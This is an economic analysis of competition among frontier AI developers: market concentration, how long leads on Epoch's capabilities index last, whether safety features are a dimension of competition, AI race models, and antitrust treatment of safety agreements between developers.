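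The US threshold for a highly concentrated market, an HHI above 1,800, is much easier to apply. Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares alone would keep the index above that level until other developers' combined sales reached about $84 billion a year. Even then, it would fall below 1,800 only if those sales were spread over very many small firms. If Google made all of those sales, the HHI would be about 3,500. So this market is almost certainly highly concentrated at any one time, although the figures can't establish which firm is first.

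Thomas recommends more empirical research, especially surveys, for questions that such limits can't settle. Existing survey figures need checking before use. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) gives Anthropic 32% of business use, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, but includes no source or method. A survey for competition purposes would also need to ask, besides which model a company uses, what the company would do if that model cost 5% more or if its quality stopped improving, and whether it had ever moved its main work from one developer to another.

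## How long a lead lasts among frontier AI developers

Public test scores give a fairly good record of how often frontier AI developers have overtaken one another. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

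OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release on 14 March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then passed it, the first of 17 models to take the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times and takes this as a sign of much fiercer competition. But that figure counts any change of leading model, even when a firm replaces its own best model and no rival has overtaken it.

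### Changes of model and changes of firm

A later table from Epoch AI gives each model's developer, score and release date, which is enough to work out how long each firm led.

| Leading firm | From | Days | Its leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
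| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Unfinished | Claude Fable 5 |

In the 1,183 days before Fable 5 came out, OpenAI led for 1,014 (86%), Anthropic for 124 (10%) and Google for 45 (4%). The lead passed between firms eight times in that period, and a ninth time when Fable 5 came out. The other eight times the leading model changed, one OpenAI model replaced another. Excluding GPT-4's first year, OpenAI still led for 80% of the remaining days.

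The lead passed from one firm to another nine times in 1,183 days, so a firm led for about 19 weeks on average, compared with seven weeks for a typical model. That average combines very different patterns for OpenAI and its rivals. OpenAI lost the lead about once for every 203 days it spent in front, while its rivals' four finished leads lasted 42 days on average. OpenAI took the lead back each time, so Anthropic and Google never overtook each other.

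If every sale had gone to the firm with the best model at the time, the HHI for the whole period would be about 7,470, compared with 5,000 if two firms had each led for half of it.

These figures depend on how same-day releases and conflicting release dates are handled. When two firms release models on the same day, the one with the higher score takes the lead and the other is credited with no days in the lead. This matters for 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Anthropic led a different index that day, but only because nobody had yet scored the OpenAI model. Epoch's two pages imply release dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro six days apart, and the table uses the earlier date.

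### Leads smaller than the measurement error

Epoch counts any increase in the top estimated score as a change of leader, however small, and warns that some of these differences are within the margin of error. Its later table gives a 90% interval for nearly every score. In 15 of the 17 changes of model, the two models' intervals overlap, or one model's interval includes the other's fixed score. The new leader was clearly ahead only when o1-mini overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet and when o1 overtook o1-mini. Only the first of these was a change of firm, because OpenAI made both o1-mini and o1. They were among its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

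Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, because models take many of the same tests and their errors may partly cancel out. Epoch thinks that several leads would lengthen only moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes. Still, as a stricter check, suppose a model takes the lead only when its whole interval is above the current leader's. The lead then changes firms only twice before June 2026. Gemini 3 Pro takes it in November 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro takes it back for OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI leads for 91% of the days, Google for 9% and Anthropic for none.

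This rule favours the firm already in front, so it probably overstates OpenAI's dominance. But under both methods, one firm led for most of the period, and many of the changes of leader may have been ties.

The most recent change of leader in the table, for example, depends on which version of Epoch's scores is used. In the data published with Epoch's article on leads, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead of Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00, and the article calls it the leader. Epoch's later scores put Fable 5 ahead by 162.48 to 161.71. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks, and a shift of about one point in the gap between these two models changes which firm led in the early summer of 2026.

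### The second half of 2026

On the later scores, none of the models that OpenAI released in July passed Fable 5, but GPT-6 Astra did in early September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* scores Astra at 166, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Anthropic's lead had therefore lasted almost three months.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names them as the top two models on the ECI. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of lead between firms since GPT-4. It doesn't list them, but the total would fit nine changes up to Fable 5, one for Astra in September and one for each of the November models. If Anthropic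 is counted as the leader over the summer, OpenAI led on about 75% to 81% of all days up to the end of November, depending on who led in the autumn.

Which model leads also depends on the test. When Astra topped the ECI in September, Lee's scores for software engineering alone put Fable 5.1 ahead, 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a rival index, had the two models tied, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable 5.1.

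By late November, three firms could each claim first place on a different measure. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Arena, a website where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. IT之家's weekly summary of the Arena rankings, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), lists Fable 5.2 seventh overall but first for building web pages. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks, although *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering.

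A single performance index can show frequent overtaking even when each firm keeps a steady lead with its own group of buyers. It can also miss overtaking within one kind of work.

### Whether better performance moves sales

OpenAI had the highest ECI score on 320 of the 365 days of 2025. Yet Anthropic, Google and xAI held the largest shares of tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter that year. Demirer and colleagues report that Anthropic reached 50% early in the year, after releasing Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Google reached just over 40% by the middle of the year with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. In late August xAI, which has never led the ECI, took a large share with Grok Code Fast 1, an inexpensive programming model.

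Some of this mismatch comes from OpenRouter's unusual mix of customers, many of whom want a model for programming rather than the best general one. Price matters too. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues used, but 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less, so a change in first place could have directly affected only a small share of use.

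Where buyers do want the best model, sales can move within weeks. None of the ten models used most on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed in February of that year. They had about 30% of its tokens in September and about 60% in December. The most popular model for programming went from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, almost as soon as each came out. Users who wanted trivia or marketing text had not yet moved to the newest version of their favourite model.

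Most of those moves in programming were from one Anthropic model to another, so they show turnover among products, not firms. Much of xAI's share may have come from new use, since Demirer and colleagues found that Grok Code Fast 1 did not immediately draw use away from other models. If a market grows from 100 tokens to 150 and a newcomer supplies all of the extra tokens, it has a 33% share without taking any sales from other firms.

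Better models also cost more on average, so a lead can bring higher prices. In the same study, each additional point on a 100-point scale was associated with a 3.9% higher price per token, so a five-point lead would go with a price about 21% higher. But differences in score explain only about a tenth of the variation in prices, so a leader can't count on that premium.

The usage data suggest that a new release can shift sales quickly when it suits a particular kind of work, but that a narrow lead on a general index shifts few sales. This helps explain how Anthropic's revenue could pass OpenAI's after a period when OpenAI usually scored higher.

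### The case that overtaking will continue

The number of firms that might overtake the leader has grown. According to the OECD, 47 developers offered language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number with a model on the price-performance frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and models typically stayed there for a few months. Both established technology companies and newer specialists gained and lost places on the frontier.

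A place on that frontier is easier to reach than first place, because a cheap model of middling quality can qualify. A narrower count would include only firms whose best model is within 7 points of the top ECI score. That score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so at that rate these firms are less than half a year behind.

| Date | Leading firm | Nearest rival | Gap in points | Gap in months | Firms within half a year, including the leader |
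|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | OpenAI | Google | 7.5 | 6.4 | 1 |
| 1 July 2025 | OpenAI | Google | 1.7 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 1 January 2026 | OpenAI | Google | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 1 July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2 |

The gap between the best two firms narrowed in the first half of 2025 and has stayed small, but the number of firms close behind fell from five to two over the following year. By early August 2026 it had risen to four, after the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. Google's best model was just too far behind to count. Google's return with Gemini 4 in the autumn shows that a firm can recover after falling half a year behind.

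Open-weight models are the other source of pressure. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 157, a level that GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first to pass a little over four months earlier. The lag was longer for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month before Kimi K3. It reached a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier. Other firms can study and modify a published model, so even a model that never leads can help a rival improve.

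Prices also look like those of a contested market. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. In 2025 a new closed model often launched at its predecessor's price. In November 2026, however, Fable 5.2 launched at 20% less per token than Fable 5.1. Eight days later GPT-6.2 Astra launched at the same price as Fable 5.2, which was also 20% less than Astra's own predecessor.

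A narrow performance gap would push prices down, but so would falling costs. Developers don't publish their costs in enough detail to separate the two effects.

### The case that it will stop

No recent entrant has yet taken the lead. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held first place on the ECI since March 2023, and all three were already developing models then. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of creators on OpenRouter almost doubled in 2025, from 43 to 85, but most of the newcomers published open-weight models. The number of firms with closed models had reached 10 by April and was still 10 in December.

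Cost is an obvious reason. The OECD reports that the five largest US technology firms invested $400 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest $660 billion in 2026. Much of that money pays for data centres that serve customers, and a developer can rent computing power instead of buying it. But the three largest cloud companies had 74% of the world cloud market in 2023. The OECD adds that firms with their own infrastructure may cope better when energy is expensive or investors become cautious.

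Partnerships help some challengers and may weaken others. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which trains its models mainly on Amazon's cloud. Without such backing, Anthropic might never have overtaken OpenAI. However, a cloud company with a stake in a developer has less reason to overtake it. Suppose a better model of its own would earn the cloud company 5 and reduce the developer's profit by 10. If the cloud company owns a tenth of the developer, its net gain is only 4, and it would also lose fees from hosting the developer's model. This is the replacement effect again, except that the profits at risk belong partly to another firm. Amazon makes its own models, but in December 2024 its Nova Pro scored 124 on the ECI, slightly below GPT-4.

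Distribution could protect a firm even after a rival has passed it on performance. The OECD warns about default settings and about companies that bundle AI with products people already use. The technical lead might then keep changing while sales stayed with the same firms, and a count of ECI leaders would not show this.

Restricted access is a newer concern. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains that Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to anyone, but organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. These limits apply to a few sensitive fields, so they don't stop rivals from competing for most buyers. The OECD worries that selective access will favour large companies in areas like cloud computing, cybersecurity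 and finance.

Restricting a model's release also makes the record of leads less complete. Epoch's data include an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but no ECI score for it. If it was better than the models on sale at the time, Anthropic was ahead before its public lead began. A firm that delays a release for safety reasons can also be ahead of a rival that appears to lead.

### AI that speeds up its owner's research

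The strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI models can help develop their successors. The OECD, drawing on the economists Korinek and Vipra among others, lists self-improving models with data feedback and customer lock-in as possible sources of a first-mover advantage.

A small model shows when such feedback would matter. Suppose two firms would otherwise improve at the same rate of r points a year. Each point of lead makes the leader's research faster by a fraction a. The follower also learns from the leader's released products and published work, which closes the gap at a yearly rate of c. Then:

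yearly growth rate of the gap = r × a − c

Suppose r is 14, the recent rate on the ECI, and each point of lead makes research 5% faster. If the follower learns nothing, the gap grows at 70% a year, compounded continuously, so a two-point lead doubles about every year. Imitation at a rate c of 0.7 offsets this growth and keeps the gap constant. If c is higher, the follower catches up.

The leader must also keep the benefit to itself. A developer that sells its best programming model also sells it to companies that work for rivals, and perhaps to the rivals themselves. It gains an advantage over them mainly by using a model before releasing it, or by keeping a stronger version for its own staff.

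Nobody has published a good estimate of a or c for frontier developers, but Epoch's scores offer some indirect evidence. The frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5 in June 2026. Developers' models improved greatly over that time, so if the models were speeding up research a lot, we might expect the second rate to be higher. The gap between the best two firms didn't grow after the middle of 2025 either.

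This evidence is limited because the index may not measure later progress in the same units as earlier progress, and research may have become harder at about the same pace as the tools improved. Progress may also have been faster in the autumn of 2026. Globaia puts the frontier at 174, which is 8 points above Astra's score in September, while the earlier trend would have added about 3 by the end of November. But Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, while Epoch's table gave it 126. Epoch had evidently recalculated the scores, which may explain part of the jump.

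Direct tests suggest that models are still some way from replacing researchers. Hong tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This counts against the idea that a leader can already hand over its research to its models. The models could still have a smaller effect, because a tool that falls short of an employee can save employees a lot of time.

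### Observations that would separate the two cases

Further changes of leading model would say little, but other observations would be more informative.

| What to observe | If overtaking continues | If it is stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best two firms, in months | Stays small or reverses | Grows from one release to the next |
| The leader's rate of progress after it takes the lead | Similar to its rivals' | Faster than its rivals' |
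| Delay before open-weight models catch up | Stays at roughly four to seven months | Lengthens |
| Firms that reach first place | A firm that has never led gets there | One of the three past leaders drops out |
| Price of the best model | Falls when a rival draws level | Rises while weaker models get cheaper |
| Buyers' main supplier | Changes when another firm does better at their work | Stays the same even then |

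The gap in months is probably the most useful of these measures, because it can widen before anyone notices that overtaking has stopped. Estimating it requires several releases from each firm, since the gap jumps whenever the leader releases a model and shrinks when a rival releases one. The leader's rate of progress is the best test of the feedback argument, but it has to be compared with rivals' rates, because nobody's lead would become safer if all developers sped up together.

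A long lead by itself would at first be weak evidence that the leader had become harder to overtake. OpenAI lost first place five times in 1,014 days. If its daily chance of losing the lead stayed the same, it would have about a 17% chance of leading for an uninterrupted year. The chance of leading for two years would be about 3%, so a lead that long would be much harder to explain by luck. For Anthropic or Google, whose past leads were much shorter, even one year would be surprising.

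Public scores don't show a lead that a developer keeps inside the company. To detect one, outsiders would need to know when developers finished their models, how long they used them before release, and how much faster the developers' research went in the meantime.

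## When a safety feature counts as a dimension of competition

A developer may delay releasing a finished model to test it for safety. It may lose sales to a rival as a result, or it may attract buyers who want a well-tested product. The outcome depends on whether safety is a dimension of competition, meaning a product attribute that firms adjust to win buyers from rivals.

### Four conditions

A feature is a dimension of competition if it meets four conditions:

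1. Buyers can observe it, either themselves or through a tester they trust.
2. Buyers value it.
3. It changes which firm they buy from.
4. Firms adjust it in response to what rivals offer.

The second condition alone is not enough, because firms may not compete on a feature even when buyers care about it. Car buyers presumably always wanted to survive a crash, but they could hardly compare cars on safety until the US government began publishing crash-test results in 1979. Buyers may also value a feature too little to act on it. Someone who would pay $1 a month for better privacy won't switch to a more private app that costs $5 a month more. And if a law requires the same protection from every firm and none goes beyond it, firms don't compete on that protection, however much buyers care about it.

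A feature may also fail the fourth condition because rivals have agreed not to improve it. An authority investigating such an agreement therefore has to ask what the firms would do without it.

If buyers dislike a safety feature, the second condition fails, but the other three may still hold. If they do, firms can win buyers by weakening the feature.

### Four features that people call safety

"Safety" in AI models can mean several features, and they do very differently on this test.

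| Feature | Can buyers observe it? | Do buyers value it? | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and data protection for the user | Reliability mostly, data protection hardly | Yes | Improves what buyers can check |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Yes, whenever the model refuses | Some do, others dislike it | Could strengthen or weaken it |
| Protection of third parties | Rarely | Little, unless they would get the blame | Leaves it out if it is costly |
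| Testing or delay before release | The delay, but not how good the tests were | They value the result but dislike the wait | Shortens it, unless buyers trust the tests |

Reliability is the most likely of these features to count as a dimension of competition, because a company that uses a model to process invoices will notice the model's mistakes and lose money on them. The company can't see what the developer does with its data, so it has to rely on contracts and audits.

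Buyers value refusals differently. A school may want a model that won't explain how to make a weapon, while a chemist is annoyed when a model refuses an innocent question. Both would prefer a model that is better at telling dangerous requests from innocent ones. Developers could therefore compete to make refusals more accurate, even while competition reduces the number of refusals.

If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers even if it never bought anything from the developer. Some buyers may still care about harm to third parties because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity if an AI system they run causes it.

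How AI buyers choose is an empirical question, but economic theory gives reasons to expect firms to supply too little of some safety features.

### Which buyers set the quality

In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence considered a seller that charges everyone the same price. Such a seller chooses quality to suit the marginal buyer, the one who is only just willing to buy, because that buyer limits how far the price can rise. At a given number of sales:

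seller's extra revenue = number of buyers × marginal buyer's valuation

value to all buyers = number of buyers × average valuation

Suppose a product costs 2 per buyer to supply. Six buyers value it at 15 each and four at 12, so the seller charges 12, sells to all ten and makes a profit of 100. Adding a safeguard would cost another 2 per buyer. The first six buyers would value the safeguard at 4 each and the other four at 1 each. With the safeguard, the seller could charge 13 and keep all ten buyers, or charge 19 and sell only to the six. Either way, its profit would fall to 90. The seller therefore leaves the safeguard out, although the ten buyers together value it at 28 and providing it to all of them would cost only 20.

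The seller can also supply too much safety. If the six placed no value on the safeguard and the four valued it at 4 each, the seller could charge everyone 15 and earn 110. It would then supply a safeguard that costs 20 but is worth only 16. Spence's result therefore implies that the buyers closest to leaving have too much influence on safety, not that safety is always too low.

### Quality that buyers cannot judge

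Buyers can judge some qualities before they buy, such as colour, and others only by using the product, such as taste. Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out in 1973 that some qualities, which they called credence qualities, remain hidden even after use. In their example, a customer may never learn whether a repair was necessary. A safeguard against a rare disaster is usually a credence quality, because a model may go for years without trouble whether it has a good safeguard or none.

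Suppose a safeguard costs 2 and buyers would pay 3 for it if they could be sure it was there. Half of the products on sale have it, but buyers can't tell which, so they will pay about 1.5 extra for any of them. A firm gets that 1.5 whether or not it spends 2 on the safeguard, so every firm has a reason to leave it out. Once they all do, buyers stop paying extra.

An independent tester can fix this. If certifying the safeguard costs 0.5 per user, the firm spends 2.5 in total and buyers will pay 3. But buyers have to trust the tester, and the test has to measure the danger they care about.

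### When the benefit goes to outsiders

Testing doesn't help if buyers are fully informed but most of the benefit goes to someone else. Suppose a safeguard costs 2 per user and is worth 1 to the user and 5 to other people. It is worth having, because its total value of 6 exceeds its cost. But a firm that adds it must raise its price by 2 to cover the cost, and its users will pay only 1 more, so they will leave for a rival that omits it.

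If the safeguard were worth 3 to the user, competition would supply it. A firm that added it could charge 2.50 more, cover the cost and still offer a better deal than its rivals. The two rules are:

competition supplies it if: value to user > cost

it is worth having if: value to user + value to others > cost

A safeguard that costs 2 and is worth 5 to others is worth having even if users dislike it, as long as they would pay less than 3 to avoid it. Some refusals may be safeguards of this kind.

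The example assumes that buyers are alike, know what they are getting and can switch freely. It also assumes that all firms have the same costs and none has to pay for harm to outsiders. Legal liability for that harm could change the result. A firm that omits the safeguard saves 2 but loses the 1 its users would have paid for it, so it gains 1. If the firm expected to pay for more than a fifth of the harm of 5, it would do better to include the safeguard.

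Less competition would not by itself solve the problem, because a monopolist would also have to spend 2 on a safeguard for which its users would pay only 1. But a firm with a large lead can more easily afford the loss. In the earlier quality-ladder example, a leader one unit ahead earned 1 per sale, and adding this safeguard would eliminate that profit. A leader five units ahead would earn 4 per sale instead of 5. The common argument that a dominant developer would be more careful therefore depends on its willingness to give up profit.

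### The cost of delay in a leapfrogging race

In a market where firms leapfrog one another, testing that delays a release also shortens the model's time in the lead. Suppose a model is ready today and a rival will pass it in seven weeks, which is about the median time in the lead for models that led the Epoch Capabilities Index. If testing takes four of those weeks, the model leads for only three and loses 57% of its time in front.

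That figure assumes that the rival's release date is fixed, that every week in the lead is worth the same, and that a model earns nothing extra once it is second. It also assumes that the developer can't run the tests while it finishes other work and that buyers won't pay more for a tested model. To make up for the delay, the tested model would have to earn 2.3 times as much per week.

The loss is smaller under other reasonable assumptions. If the rival has a one-in-seven chance of releasing its model each week, a firm that tests for four weeks loses about 46% of its expected lead. And four weeks is only 21% of a firm's average lead, which was about 19 weeks because firms often replaced their own best models.

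Much of what the developer loses goes to whichever rival leads in the meantime, so society loses less than the developer does. Buyers go four weeks without a better model, which may be worth accepting if the tests prevent serious harm.

If every developer tested for four more weeks, each model would still lead for seven weeks. Each developer might therefore prefer a rule requiring all of them to test longer over doing so alone. Buyers would get every model four weeks later. The effect on buyers would be larger if developers began work on each model only after releasing the previous one, because the time between releases would rise from seven weeks to eleven and progress would slow by 36%.

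### Races to the bottom

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models an extreme version of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

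A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The letter e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same precaution:

s = μ / (n × e), or 1 if that is smaller

When μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a precaution level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Reducing enmity lowers that chance. If the loser of a two-team race still gets half the prize, e is 0.5 and both teams take full precautions.

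Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. If all capabilities are public, the leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead divided by e, because otherwise the second team would cut its own precautions just enough to win. With two teams and the same values as before, the lead and the level of precaution both average one third. The average chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when no team knows any capabilities.

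These numbers depend on the model's assumption that there is one race with one prize. A developer that loses first place for seven weeks can try again, so it has less reason to take a large risk. The model would be more realistic if AI sped up research so much that one lead became permanent. The model also leaves out buyers, courts and newspapers, so the only things restraining a team are its own wish to avoid disaster and its lead over the others.

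Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that developers already have market, legal and reputational reasons to be careful, though competition may leave these too weak. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in September 2026 that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. His argument is plausible for dangers that buyers can see and would suffer themselves, but much less so for dangers to outsiders.

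Legal liability can cover harm to outsiders, but only up to what the developer could pay. A firm worth 100 that might cause harm of 1,000 would pay for at most a tenth of it. Reputation gives a firm a reason to prevent harm only if people can trace the harm to that firm.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield would therefore strengthen these incentives, for example through public praise and criticism, economic rewards from governments or buyers, and penalties for dangerous kinds of development. They add that developers could agree to share the gains from winning, which lowers e in the race model. Whether the race model or this reply is closer to the truth depends mostly on how large the outside incentives are compared with the value of being first, which neither work measures.

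### Safety and privacy in competition rulings

Courts and authorities have treated safety as something firms compete on, sometimes where an economist would doubt that buyers cared about it. The US Supreme Court did so most directly in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings.

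The court rejected the defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It reasoned that competition benefits "all elements of a bargain", including quality, service, safety and durability. If competition in some field is harmful, Congress has to make the exception. The court was aware that a building's safety also matters to people who never hired the engineer, but it did not separate their interests from the client's.

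Smog control is a harder case because drivers gained little from it. In 1969 the US government sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce air pollution. A driver who paid for such equipment would have shared the cleaner air with millions of others, so few drivers had a reason to buy it.

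The carmakers still had reason to fear competition. Under California's law, the state could require pollution-control equipment once it had approved at least two devices. In 1964 it approved four, all from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers then fitted their own equipment a year earlier than they had said they could. Regulation had made pollution control a dimension of competition without any change in what buyers wanted. The carmakers settled the suit in 1969 without admitting guilt, so no court ruled on the government's theory.

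The European Commission did rule on a similar theory in 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had legitimately worked together on a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, but they also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that they had the technology to clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum and had assured one another they would not compete to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

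Buyers cared about how often they had to refill the tank, but most of the benefit of cleaner exhaust went to other people. The Commission didn't have to prove that anyone would have switched to a cleaner car, because it treated the agreement as restrictive by its purpose. The legal standard is therefore easier to meet than the four conditions. If firms agree not to improve a feature, an authority may infer that they were worried about competing on it.

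In merger cases, where there is no such agreement to interpret, the analysis is closer to the four conditions, and the same feature can be a dimension of competition in one market but barely matter in another. When the European Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it noted that thousands of users had moved to more private messaging services after the deal was announced, but it concluded that most messaging apps did not compete mainly on privacy. Two years later, when it reviewed Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn, it regarded privacy as an important part of competition between professional networks, partly because the German network Xing offered users more choice about their data.

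### Agreements that might restrain competition

If AI developers compete on safety, an agreement between them about safety may restrain that competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it.

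The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow down together until safety research could catch up. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could see this as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

Agreements on safety vary a good deal in how much rivalry they remove. As a rough guide:

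| What the developers agree on | Rivalry it could remove | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Warning one another of attacks and flaws in models | Very little | Low |
| Common methods of testing | Some, if the methods favour certain firms | Depends on how they set the methods and who can take part |
| A minimum safeguard for all | Lower prices or better performance from omitting it | Uncertain |
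| A maximum that nobody will exceed | Rivalry on safety itself | High, as in the car cases |
| Release dates or the pace of development | Rivalry on performance | High |

The worked example shows why an agreement on a minimum safeguard is hard to defend under antitrust law. If every firm agrees to add the safeguard that costs 2, and prices rise by 2, each user pays 2 for something worth 1 and so loses 1, while other people gain 5. Antitrust law mainly protects the buyers in the affected market, so the usual analysis would include the loss of 1 and might leave out the gain of 5. If users valued the safeguard at 3, they would gain from the agreement, but competing firms would have added the safeguard anyway. An agreement is therefore most useful when users value the safeguard at less than it costs, which is also when the usual defence, that buyers benefit, is weakest.

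The case for strict treatment of joint slowdowns starts from the decision on engineers. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, thinks that decision may bar courts and agencies from accepting any loss of competition in exchange for safety. Another contributor notes that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes how this could happen in AI, where a developer that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model is allowed to pass it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that companies were asking for barriers to entry along with an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

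Joint security work can also protect the firms doing it from competition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly working together in April to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In the same article, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief said only that his staff monitored such things. If the three firms can prevent copying, their leads will last longer, whether or not security improves.

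The best opposing argument is that preventing a catastrophe doesn't restrain competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophic harm increase output, Clubic reports. He also thinks they are protected by the law on ancillary restraints, which allows firms to accept a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. His first point is strong if the danger is great enough, since a disaster that destroyed the market would also harm buyers. A court would still need evidence of how likely the disaster was and how much the agreement would reduce the risk.

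John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the developers hurt their case by talking about a slowdown, when they could have proposed to develop safety protocols together and treated slower releases as a consequence. This is good legal advice, but buyers would wait just as long for new models either way. Roger Alford, a law professor and former Justice Department official, warns that developers who agreed *not* to use some safety measure could face a charge of fixing quality, much as the carmakers did.

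A developer may also be able to slow down without cooperating with its rivals. The US subscribers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI don't object to that, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). But their complaint cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If that pressure is as strong as the employees said, few developers will slow down alone for long.

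### US guidance on collaboration

American developers have had little official guidance on any of this since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies advised firms to consult the statutes and case law instead, according to the American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026). They asked for public comments on new guidance in February 2026, and the comment period closed in May. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December. The Justice Department issued a memo on AI on 3 December, but it concerns the controls that companies should have on their own use of AI, according to Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026).

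Restoring the old guidelines would not help the leading developers much. Those guidelines protected most collaborations whose members had a combined market share of no more than 20%. The research group ICLE wants to restore that threshold and add a 25% threshold for joint research. Anthropic and OpenAI together have far more than 25% of the most broadly defined AI market, on any of the revenue figures.

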